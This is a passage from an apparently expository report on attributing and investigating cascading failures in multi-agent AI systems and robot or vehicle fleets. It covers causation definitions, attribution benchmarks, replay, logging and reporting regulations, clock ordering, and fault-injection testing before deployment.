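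Inevitability is also hard to apply to agents that behave partly at random, as language models usually do. Suppose investigators reran a failed six-step task many times from the end of each step and found that the chance of failure was 10 per cent after step 1, then 40, 45, 80, 97 and 100 per cent. Strictly, failure became inevitable only at step 6, when the team submitted its wrong answer. If the threshold for inevitability is 95 per cent, failure became inevitable at step 5, and if it is 75 per cent, at step 4. Different agents may have acted at those steps, so the choice of threshold can determine which agent is blamed.

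Randomness also makes it harder to identify the decisive error. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, 42 per cent of failed runs succeeded when the researchers resumed them partway through without changing anything. Correcting an irrelevant step would therefore have seemed to reverse the failure about as often.

Halpern and Pearl developed a more careful definition, called actual causation, for cases with a backup cause. In Halpern's later version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

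1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have changed the outcome, if certain other facts had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, mention Halpern's example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple test. The definition allows us to hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock would have broken the bottle whatever he did.

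The same reasoning applies to the footbridge case. If we hold fixed that the closed bridge never stopped the robot, a correct battery report would have saved the delivery, so the battery agent's error was the actual cause. The three definitions therefore give different answers for the same lost parcel. Under one, there was no decisive error; under another, failure became inevitable with the map agent's error; and under the third, the battery agent's error was the actual cause. If the two errors had taken effect at the same moment, then under Halpern's later version the pair would be the cause and each error would be part of it.

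Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applied actual causation to teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation. They propose that an agent's responsibility should depend on how many actual causes it takes part in and on whether it can manipulate its own share of the blame. In simulation, different definitions of causation led to different shares of responsibility.

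Finding the cause of a failure can take a lot of computation because the cause may be a combination of decisions. A run with 50 decisions contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its time on the combinations that look promising. This still requires predicting what would have happened after each change, and with a language model the only direct way to find out is to run the model again.

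### How often attribution tools are right

Research on failure attribution usually starts from Who&When, a May 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. The benchmark's logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues found that the missing inputs made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the cases.

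TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records each agent's inputs, its configuration and the system's design. The best method for reading the logs was a language-model agent that searched the records and looked up details as needed. The table shows how its accuracy changed with the information available.

| Benchmark | Information available | Agent right | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|
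| Who&When, best result in 2025 | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full log, but not the task's correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant | Full log and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full log, correct answer and the ability to rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Step accuracy roughly doubled between the first row and the fourth, and most of the improvement seems to have come from fuller logs rather than better tools. Given only outputs, the newer tool did little better on TraceElephant than the 2025 methods did on Who&When, though this comparison is rough because the datasets differ. This is encouraging for operators, who can choose what to record but can't do much about how well language models reason.

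Other researchers have continued to work on Who&When. Wang and colleagues used a language model to map which steps depended on which others, and report improving step accuracy by up to 8.27 per cent over earlier methods. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first filters the log for abnormal passages, which raised the accuracy of six existing methods by 11.2 per cent at identifying the agent and 7.7 per cent at identifying the step. *AgenTracer* trained a small model specifically for attribution and reports that it beat much larger general models by up to 18.18 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark, but finds that every method is markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

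Some of these gains may be luck. With 184 cases, a score of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, and researchers who keep testing new methods on the same cases will eventually find one that scores well on those cases by chance.

Attribution tools perform very poorly on long logs. Wang and colleagues cite Who&When results in which the tools identified the faulty step in about 15 per cent of ten-step runs and almost none of the runs of about a hundred steps. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time in a ten-step run, so the tools were barely better than chance even on short runs. A fleet's planning log for a single shift could be far longer than a hundred steps.

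People don't always agree on which agent and step caused a failure either. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' experts had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Language models that judge failures also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three of them the same team answers and correct answers, and they still differed on the details of what had gone wrong.

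Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. But injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The records can also reveal where the error is, so *BLADE* (2026) removed that data before testing its tool. For one type of team, BLADE counts a step as correct if the tool identifies any turn by the right agent in the right round, which is another reason not to compare scores across benchmarks.

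Failure-attribution tools do better on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a language-model agent that could run code and tests classified failures in software tasks almost as consistently as people did. Its agreement score was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Part of its job was to distinguish an agent's mistake from a defective task, which is much easier than finding the faulty step among a hundred.

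Chen and colleagues used language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models may well do better, but they can't recover unrecorded inputs or determine which definition of cause is right.

### Replaying a run with one change

Many tools presented as tests of "what would have happened" never rerun the agents. Wang and colleagues' method, for example, prompts a language model to predict the result of the corrected run. In counterfactual replay, researchers restore the team to its state just before a suspected error, replace that step and let the agents continue. They also need to resume the run with the step unchanged, because the agents' behavior varies randomly and a second attempt may succeed without the correction.

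Huang and colleagues did both for seven combinations of team and task, with 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each. The table shows the percentage of failed runs that succeeded after a replay.

| Team | Task | Nothing changed | One error repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | General knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat | General knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev | General knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% |
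| MathChat | Olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat | School mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One | General assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX | Web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The first four improvements are too large to be chance, while the last three results show no clear effect. Without the unchanged replays, the repair on school mathematics would have looked as successful as those on general knowledge, although it probably achieved little. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the repairs and may be more capable than some of the models it corrected, so some rescued runs may have benefited from a better answer and not just the removal of an error.

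Repairs hardly helped the last two teams in the table, whose tasks probably most resemble a long real operation. Magentic-One was also very unpredictable, as only 37 per cent of its successful runs succeeded again when the researchers resumed them without changing anything.

Testing every step of a 50-step run by replay, with 20 repaired and 20 unchanged continuations per step, would take 2,000 reruns, or about 100 hours of computing at three minutes each. If a log-reading tool first narrowed the search to five steps, the same test would take ten hours. Huang and colleagues called replaying every run prohibitively costly and tested a sample.

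Replay has improved attribution only slightly so far. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or six more correct answers in 220 cases, and gave two more correct answers for the agent. The tool reran only the candidates it had already picked from the log, so replay could not help if the true step was not among them.

A replay can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored several copies of each. For simplicity, they used a fixed program instead of a language model, but its tools failed at random. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random-number sequence. Once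 they restored that too, every copy matched the original.

The final scores were the same in every case, so the mismatch did no harm in this test, but a check of final scores alone would have missed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event to test the claim by replay and to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original. They found that none of the replay methods they examined reports this. An exact match may be impossible when a team uses a language model on another company's servers. Investigators would then have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

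They also warn against correcting what an agent was told without undoing the damage. If robot 5 is already stuck in the grass, giving its planner the right position for robot 4 will not show whether that information would have prevented the accident, so the replay has to begin before robot 5 swerved.

### Accident inquiries and physical machines

At current accuracy, an attribution tool could help investigators decide where to look first, but its answer should not count as a finding. Investigators often know that a crash should not have happened without knowing what the correct plan would have been, so the most relevant scores come from tests where the tool was not given the correct answer. At those scores, a tool using full logs would name the wrong agent in about 41 of 100 accidents and the wrong step in about 74. Chen and colleagues counted only the tool's top answer. It would be more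 useful to an inquiry to know how often the true cause appears on a shortlist of five, which investigators could then test by replay.

The critic-based traceback for learned teams scored much higher, but its tests used small simulated teams with obvious injected faults. The two lines of research also define the cause differently.

Applying failure attribution to robots creates further problems. In TraceElephant, exactly one component acts at a time, so the steps always have a clear order. Robots act simultaneously, so the apparent order of their actions depends on how well their clocks agree. Investigators can restore a text conversation from a file, but they can replay a collision only in a simulator. A worn wheel sensor might not show up in the text log at all, because the log would show a planner reasoning correctly from a wrong position.

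The lists of failure types also need changes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, depend on the agents sharing one process. They don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, as robots from different companies would. Failure rates may also differ between language-model agents and older kinds of agent. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared teams of each kind when some members were unreliable, and found the language-model teams more reliable across various network layouts.

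A military headquarters resembles these experiments more closely than a robot fleet does, because its staff work largely through written reports. If language-model agents summarised those reports for one another, a false sighting under an official heading might spread as easily as the claims about company policy did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. This is a guess based on tests with office-style tasks. Checking it would require replaying realistic staff exercises with a known false report, and the armed forces would probably keep the results secret.

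## What deployed systems must record and report

The best tools for tracing failures among language-model agents became much more accurate once researchers gave them more complete logs. For vehicles and robots, the law and the operator determine how complete the logs are. Most of the rules came from investigations of single crashes, so they produce good records of an impact but poor records of how a problem spread from one vehicle to another.

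### The records a reconstruction needs

On the invented campus, robot 4 stopped on the path on Monday, a bad map halted the fleet on Tuesday, and the assistance desk ran out of staff on Wednesday. An investigator who arrived a week later would need five kinds of records to tell these three failures apart.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each robot's clock error, and when it last corrected its clock | Whether robot 5 swerved before or after robot 4 stopped |
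| Every message, with its sender and receiver | Whether robot 4 warned robot 5 |
| What each robot observed and decided | Whether robot 5 swerved because of robot 4 or something else |
| The software and map version on each robot | Whether all ten robots were using the same bad map |
| The state of shared services, such as the network and the assistance desk | Whether robots stopped while waiting for an answer |

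Operators are perhaps most likely to neglect the last row, because that evidence isn't on the robots.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) drew up a similar list for software agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, such as a web browser. They match each item to the causes it could reveal, which may lie in the system's design or training, in its surroundings, or in an error by the agent, such as overlooking an input. Developers should also keep a change log for each version so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

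Two accidents involving the same automated vehicle illustrate the need for detailed records. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a coarse database could list both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

Their framework mainly covers one agent and its tools. For a cascade, investigators need the same logs from every nearby agent, including those that seemed healthy, and that can be a lot of material. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an inquiry into an incident involving about 1,200 agents. The inquiry drew on more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one a minute would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

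### Putting events in order

Suppose two delivery vans each log a fault, van A at 12:00:00.000 and van B at 12:00:00.050. Their clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, and nobody knows which is ahead. A failed 150 milliseconds before B if A's clock is ahead, but 50 milliseconds after B if B's clock is ahead. The timestamps therefore can't show which van failed first.

If every clock is within ε of the correct time, two clocks can differ by as much as 2ε, so their timestamps are sure to put two events in the right order only if the events are more than 2ε apart. Ordering faults 50 milliseconds apart would require each clock to be accurate to better than 25 milliseconds.

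Clocks also drift. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 72 milliseconds an hour. Vehicles can correct this by satellite or over a network, but the failure under investigation may have cut the connection. After five hours without a correction, two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be 0.72 seconds apart.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if any of these is true:

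1. Both took place in the same agent, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* happened before some other event, which happened before *b*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that neither could have affected the other through the messages sent. Concurrent events need not have occurred at the same moment.

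If van A sent a message after its fault, and van B received it before its own fault, then A's fault happened first, however wrong the clocks were. If the vans exchanged no messages, their faults are concurrent.

Lamport also described a simple way to track this order with counters, which he called logical clocks. Each van increases its counter between events and attaches the current number to any message it sends. A van that receives a message moves its counter past the attached number. If van A logs its fault as event 7 and sends its message as event 8, van B might log the receipt as event 9 and its own fault as event 10.

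An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number alone doesn't prove the order. Van B could have reached event 10 without hearing from A, so investigators need the messages as well as the counters.

Proof that A's fault came before B's shows that A's fault could have affected B's, but not that it did. It also rules out B's fault as a cause of A's, which can be enough to eliminate a suspected source of the failure.

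Robots also affect each other without sending messages. Robot 5 swerved because it saw that robot 4 had stopped, but Lamport's definition would treat the stop and the swerve as concurrent. An investigator could extend the definition by treating the first camera image in which robot 5 detected robot 4 standing still as the receipt of a message. This works only if robot 5 stored what it saw as well as its actions.

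### A stall without a crash

The table applies the main rules to one test case. A hundred automated vehicles stop across a city for two hours and hit nothing.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Would the vehicles record the stall? | Would the operator or manufacturer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 on event data recorders | In force | No | No |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Not yet in force | Probably, but with little detail | Depends on how regulators interpret it |
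| US crash-reporting order | In force | Not covered | No |
| California's rules | In force | Enough to count long stops | Yes, to state regulators |
| China's draft safety standard | Awaiting approval | Covered by a separate standard | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Main duties delayed | Road vehicles largely exempt | Road vehicles largely exempt |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | In force | Not specified | Not to the public |

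### Recorders in cars

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. UN Regulation 160 requires it to save this data when, for example, an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Even an emergency stop changes the speed by only about 4 km/h in that time, so a car that brakes to a halt in traffic leaves no such record. The regulation does not require the date, time or location, which protects drivers' privacy but makes it hard to match one car's record with another's.

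Automated vehicles need a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. According to a summary of April 2026 UN guidance by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the system must log the time of events such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and falling back to a safe state. It stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors only around triggering events such as collisions. A stalled car would therefore probably log when it stopped, but might keep little of its sensor data.

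The timestamps may also be too imprecise. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, requires them to be accurate only to within one second. Two cars' timestamps for the same moment could therefore differ by two seconds, which is 40 times the gap between the two vans' faults. Such records can show that a fleet stopped at about five o'clock, but not which of two neighbouring cars braked first.

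Saving a vehicle's data only when it hits something suits accidents involving one vehicle. In Monday's cascade, this would have saved data from robots 6 and 7, which collided, but not from robot 4, which had the worn sensor and hit nothing. An operator could fix this by having every vehicle within a few hundred metres save its last ten minutes of data whenever one of them crashes or stops unexpectedly.

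### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the new rule, Regulation 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027.

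The proposed UN regulation on automated driving systems relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers must continuously monitor their vehicles' performance (UN News, 2026) and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

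It may be arguable whether a stall with no crash is a significant occurrence, and governments already want to change the rules. GlobalAutoRegs listed several of their proposals in October 2026. The UK called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent and pointed out that the rules don't require a record of remote termination, a command that disables automated driving from a distance. One such command could stop a whole fleet, so its record might be the most important entry in the log.

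The European Commission proposed objective criteria for reportable occurrences and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. The UK also suggested new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, as may have happened in San Francisco. These ideas are part of a second phase of work planned for 2026 to 2028, so any changes may take years.

Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan warned that it can be hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the root cause of an accident. Better rules on recording may not solve this, but a complete log of the model's inputs would at least let investigators run it again, provided they still had the same version.

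### The American crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies would not have to report a hundred stalled robotaxis, even if tow trucks removed them all, because towing matters under the order only after a crash.

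However, the order covers part of a cascade. A vehicle counts as involved if its braking or other behaviour contributed to someone else's impact, even if it touched nothing. Suppose a robotaxi stops suddenly, and the driver behind swerves into a third car. The operator must report this within five days if, for example, someone goes to hospital. If the crash only damages property and the cost is likely to exceed $1,000, the report is due by the middle of the month after the operator learns of it. In Wuhan, rules like these would have covered the rear-end collisions but not the other stationary cars.

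Operators have to report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. If a stalled car shuts its system down and another driver hits it a minute later, the operator may not have to report the crash.

The order is also poorly suited to linking events. When two companies report the same crash, NHTSA encourages them to cite each other's report numbers but doesn't require it. NHTSA acknowledges on its website that companies sometimes reported the wrong type of automation under earlier versions of the order.

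Companies that don't comply can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also investigate incidents that don't involve a crash, but it has to learn what happened in those some other way.

Federal rules may change. On 28 July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews or clogging junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Three days later, NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance that may cover remote assistance and data reporting, but it will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

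### California and China

California already collects some of the missing information. Its Public Utilities Commission counts long stops by robotaxis, and its Department of Motor Vehicles has added reporting rules for immobilised vehicles. A regulator would therefore learn about a stall like the one in the test case, although the public might not see the details.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote in a July letter quoted by ABC7 San Francisco that the state's framework "does not adequately address how autonomous vehicles operate during major incidents". He asked for more transparency before, during and after major events, and for proof that the systems can handle large-scale incidents.

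China's draft standard focuses more on preventing stalls than on reporting them. The drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网. It would require an automated car to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. If a lost connection stopped the Wuhan fleet, this rule addresses the cause. Investigators would still depend on whatever the cars and the cloud platform had stored.

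A separate Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, requires new models of automated car to carry data recorders from January 2026. China's representative at the UN described a national regulation that is based on the UN's draft but has additional and more detailed provisions. It remains unclear whether operators will have to disclose a stall to the public.

### The EU AI Act and military systems

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as managing road traffic, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the duty to report incidents covers few systems.

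The Act largely leaves road vehicles to their own approval laws. The main one for driverless vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is already in force. The AI Act's logging rules therefore probably won't apply directly to a robotaxi operator's cars, though they could apply to an AI system that controls a city's traffic signals.

Even then, a stall might not count as a serious incident. The Act includes disruption to critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, and a traffic jam that clears by midnight is reversible. If a patient died because the jam delayed an ambulance, the incident would count, because the Act also covers deaths that a system causes indirectly.

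Systems used only for military purposes are exempt from the Act. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, senior review of many of them, and designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It also calls for auditable technology. These requirements could produce useful records before deployment, but the directive doesn't specify what a group of weapons must log in the field or require public reports of failures. It also doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply if a group of reconnaissance drones caused each other to crash.

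### Two precedents

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what a robot sensed, what it did and relevant parts of its decision-making. Winfield also co-wrote the study of ten robots moving towards a beacon. In that experiment, a recorder on the robot with failed motors would have shown commands to move but no movement, and the healthy robots' recorders would have shown why they stayed behind.

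A fleet would need a recorder at the assistance desk as well as on every robot. Someone would also have to combine the records.

US financial regulators tried to solve this problem for a whole market. They took almost five months to publish a full account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, partly because trading records were scattered among firms and exchanges. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the national securities exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows every order for shares or options from its origin, through any changes, until it is traded or cancelled. Brokers must report data to it, and began doing so in 2020, ten years after the crash.

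The audit trail's rules generally require brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of a national standard. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone may not show which of two events came first. The trail partly makes up for this by linking records. If one firm sends an order to another and both report it, investigators know the order was sent before it was received, whatever the clocks showed.

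The trail costs about $250 million a year, several times the early estimates. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of dividing the bill between exchanges and brokers, and the SEC began a wider review of the system while it continued to operate.

A fleet's trail should cost much less than the market's, which handles hundreds of billions of records a day. If 4,000 robotaxis each logged ten events a second for 20 hours, they would produce about 3 billion records. The ten-year delay may be a bigger lesson for fleets, because operators can agree on shared identifiers and clock rules much more easily while there are only a few of them.

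### Objections to keeping and sharing records

Some operators treat their records as trade secrets, as Waymo did after the blackout. NHTSA allows companies to claim confidentiality for only three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. But the narrative is where a company would explain how one vehicle's behaviour affected another.

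Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include basic facts and redacted logs in incident reports and keep the complete logs, which investigators could request. After a severe incident, investigators could also request supervised access to the system itself. This should satisfy an accident investigator, but it would be less useful to a city that needs to know where cars stopped. A list of the times and places where cars stopped on public streets would reveal much less to rivals than the software would, and publishing it a few months late would make it less useful to them.

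Privacy is harder to protect, because a record detailed enough to reconstruct a jam also shows where passengers went and who walked past the cameras. Replacing names with codes helps, although a trip from one house to one office can still identify a person. Deleting data early helps more. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic, an AI developer, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

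If operators keep logs only briefly, they may delete them before a regulator asks about an incident. California's regulator first asked Waymo about the December blackout 20 days after it happened. An operator that deleted its logs after two weeks would no longer have had them, unless it had already recognised the stall as an incident and saved them. Operators could avoid this by automatically saving the whole fleet's logs whenever an unusual number of vehicles stop at once.

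Video costs much more to store than most of the other evidence. If a robot saves two kilobytes of positions, messages and decisions ten times a second, a hundred robots working ten-hour shifts would produce about 2.2 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on one hard disk. If each robot also stored 5 megabytes of video a second, the total would be about 540 terabytes. A sensible compromise is to keep the compact log continuously and save video only around unusual events, including those that happen to a neighbouring robot.

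Companies may also fear that detailed logs will help people sue them. US law bars National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the underlying facts. Legislators could protect the analysis of fleet failures in the same way without hiding the raw logs. The logs can also help a company defend itself. If a robotaxi stops safely behind a rival's stalled car and a third vehicle hits it, the robotaxi's records may be the best evidence that its company was not at fault.

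Another objection is that collecting information about incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes this point and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Ezell and colleagues add that today's public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. Better reports would help only if regulators also had staff to compare them. If an operator filed separate reports on a hundred stalled cars, someone would still have to notice that they had all stopped within the same few minutes.

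## Testing for cascades and containing them before deployment

Good records let an operator learn from a cascade after it happens. Before release, the operator can also safely trigger cascades in a simulator to see which ones the fleet survives. Reid and colleagues describe how in two reports from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The first, from July 2025, covers teams of agents that one organisation controls. The second, written for the Australian government in August 2026, extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations.

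Both reports concern language-model agents, and the 2026 one doesn't claim to cover other kinds. Both draw on published research, and the later report also draws on consultations with people in industry. Their authors did not run the whole programme on real fleets and count the failures it prevented, so the advice is largely untested.

### Breaking the fleet on purpose

Suppose the campus fleet has grown to 100 robots. Testing starts with a map of what each robot depends on. In 2025, Reid and colleagues recommended breaking a job into stages, finding where one agent's failure could hold up the rest, and marking any task that only one agent can do. The map should show which robots share a narrow path. It should also include the chargers, the radio network, the map server and the assistance desk, because two robots that never meet can still fail together if, for example, they use the same charger.

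Next, testers inject faults. The 2026 report suggests doing this wherever work passes between agents or to an outside service, for example by removing an agent, delaying an answer or corrupting a result. Testers then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. They should try single faults first and then pairs, because a fleet that can cope with either a stopped robot or a slow assistance desk may not cope with both at once. They should also include partial faults, since the e-puck robot with dead motors did more harm than the one with no power.

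The simulator has to use the same agents the operator will deploy. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. Retraining a robot's policy does the same, so the operator would have to repeat at least the most important tests after each update.

To test a shared service, testers raise demand above its capacity to find the breaking point, then return demand to normal and watch whether the queue drains or sustains itself. A test that stops at the breaking point would miss a self-sustaining queue, which can be a much worse problem.

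Communications need several tests too. Testers can cut every robot's connection, then only some, then leave the connections up but delay the messages. They should also restore the network suddenly, because a hundred robots reconnecting in the same second may overload the server that supports them.

Developers of software agents rarely test for cascading failures. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those were about security. They add that agent frameworks rarely provide a way to inject faults.

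### Rehearsing the investigation

Injected faults also let the operator test its forensic tools, because it knows where each failure began. One group plants a fault, and another has to find it using only the records. In a hypothetical supply-chain example, Reid and colleagues measure "time to discovery", the time a manager takes to trace a crisis to one wrong number in a forecast. The 2026 report adds a test for human reviewers, who reconstruct a completed job and identify where someone could have intervened. Testers score the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and any handoffs between agents that the reviewers missed.

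A fair rehearsal would include some failures with no first failing agent, such as those caused by a bad map, to test whether the tool wrongly identifies a robot as the cause. Testers would also delete some records, since a real accident can destroy them, as the Orlando crash probably did with five memory cards. Some investigators should work from ordinary logs without the tool, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tool helped.

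The operator needs a fair number of rehearsals to estimate how often investigators find the right robot. If they find it in 45 of 50 rehearsals, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent.

### Releasing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. If results at one stage conflict with those from the previous stage, the operator should find out why before continuing. They also warn that a pilot with unusually close human supervision can hide coordination problems that appear when the supervisors leave.

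A pilot can also miss a cascade because too few of its robots meet. Ten robots make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, so a pilot with a tenth of the fleet spread over the whole campus would have about 1 per cent of the possible encounters. It might run for months without an awkward meeting on a narrow path. A more informative pilot would put the ten robots in one corner of the campus, as close together as they will be in the full fleet, and cut the assistance desk in proportion.

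### What a clean record proves

Suppose a cascade occurs in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

so after n runs without a cascade, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no cascade | Runs needed if one cascade occurs | Computing time with no cascade, at one minute per run |
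|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 weeks |

The computing time is for one machine, so a hundred machines could run the largest test in about five hours. If each run simulates a day, even a rate just under 1 in 10,000 could mean three or four cascades a year for a company with fleets on 100 campuses, because together they operate for 36,500 fleet-days a year.

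The simulator may also be too optimistic. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor when testers trust the simulator less. A factor of ten would turn 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 1,000, or about 36 cascades a year for the same company. Choosing the factor takes judgement, at least until a pilot provides real failures to compare with the simulated ones. No factor can make up for a condition missing from the simulation. For example, simulating 30,000 sunny days doesn't show how the system behaves in rain.

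Testing combinations of faults takes far longer than testing single faults. A fleet of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three (triples). If testers ran each combination 20 times at a minute per run, a single computer would need 69 days for the pairs and more than six years for the triples. A hundred computers could test the triples in about 22 days. But if each agent can fail in five ways, every triple becomes 125 combinations, and the hundred computers would need nearly eight years.

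The dependency map can reduce the number of pairs to test. If each robot in a fleet of 100 works closely with only six others, there are 300 close pairs to test instead of 4,950. Testers can also break ten robots at once, which covers 45 pairs in a single run. About 500 runs, each with ten robots chosen at random, would cover 99 per cent of all pairs. When a run goes badly, testers repeat it with fewer faults until they find the combination responsible. Both shortcuts can miss problems, because the map may leave out a dependency and ten simultaneous faults may stop the fleet before a subtler interaction can develop.

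Huo and colleagues say that agent developers have no widely accepted measure of when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, a developer can at least count how many lines of code the tests ran. No equivalent count exists for the situations a learned policy might encounter.

### Searching for rare cascades

For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer interventions and adversarial tests to repeating normal conditions many times. One method is to force the rare conditions and correct for them afterwards. Suppose a wheel sensor fails on one day in 1,000, a tenth of those failures happen in the crush between lectures, and testers want to know how often the two together cause a cascade. They create both conditions in 200 runs and get 100 cascades. The estimated rate is

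0.5 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 20,000 days.

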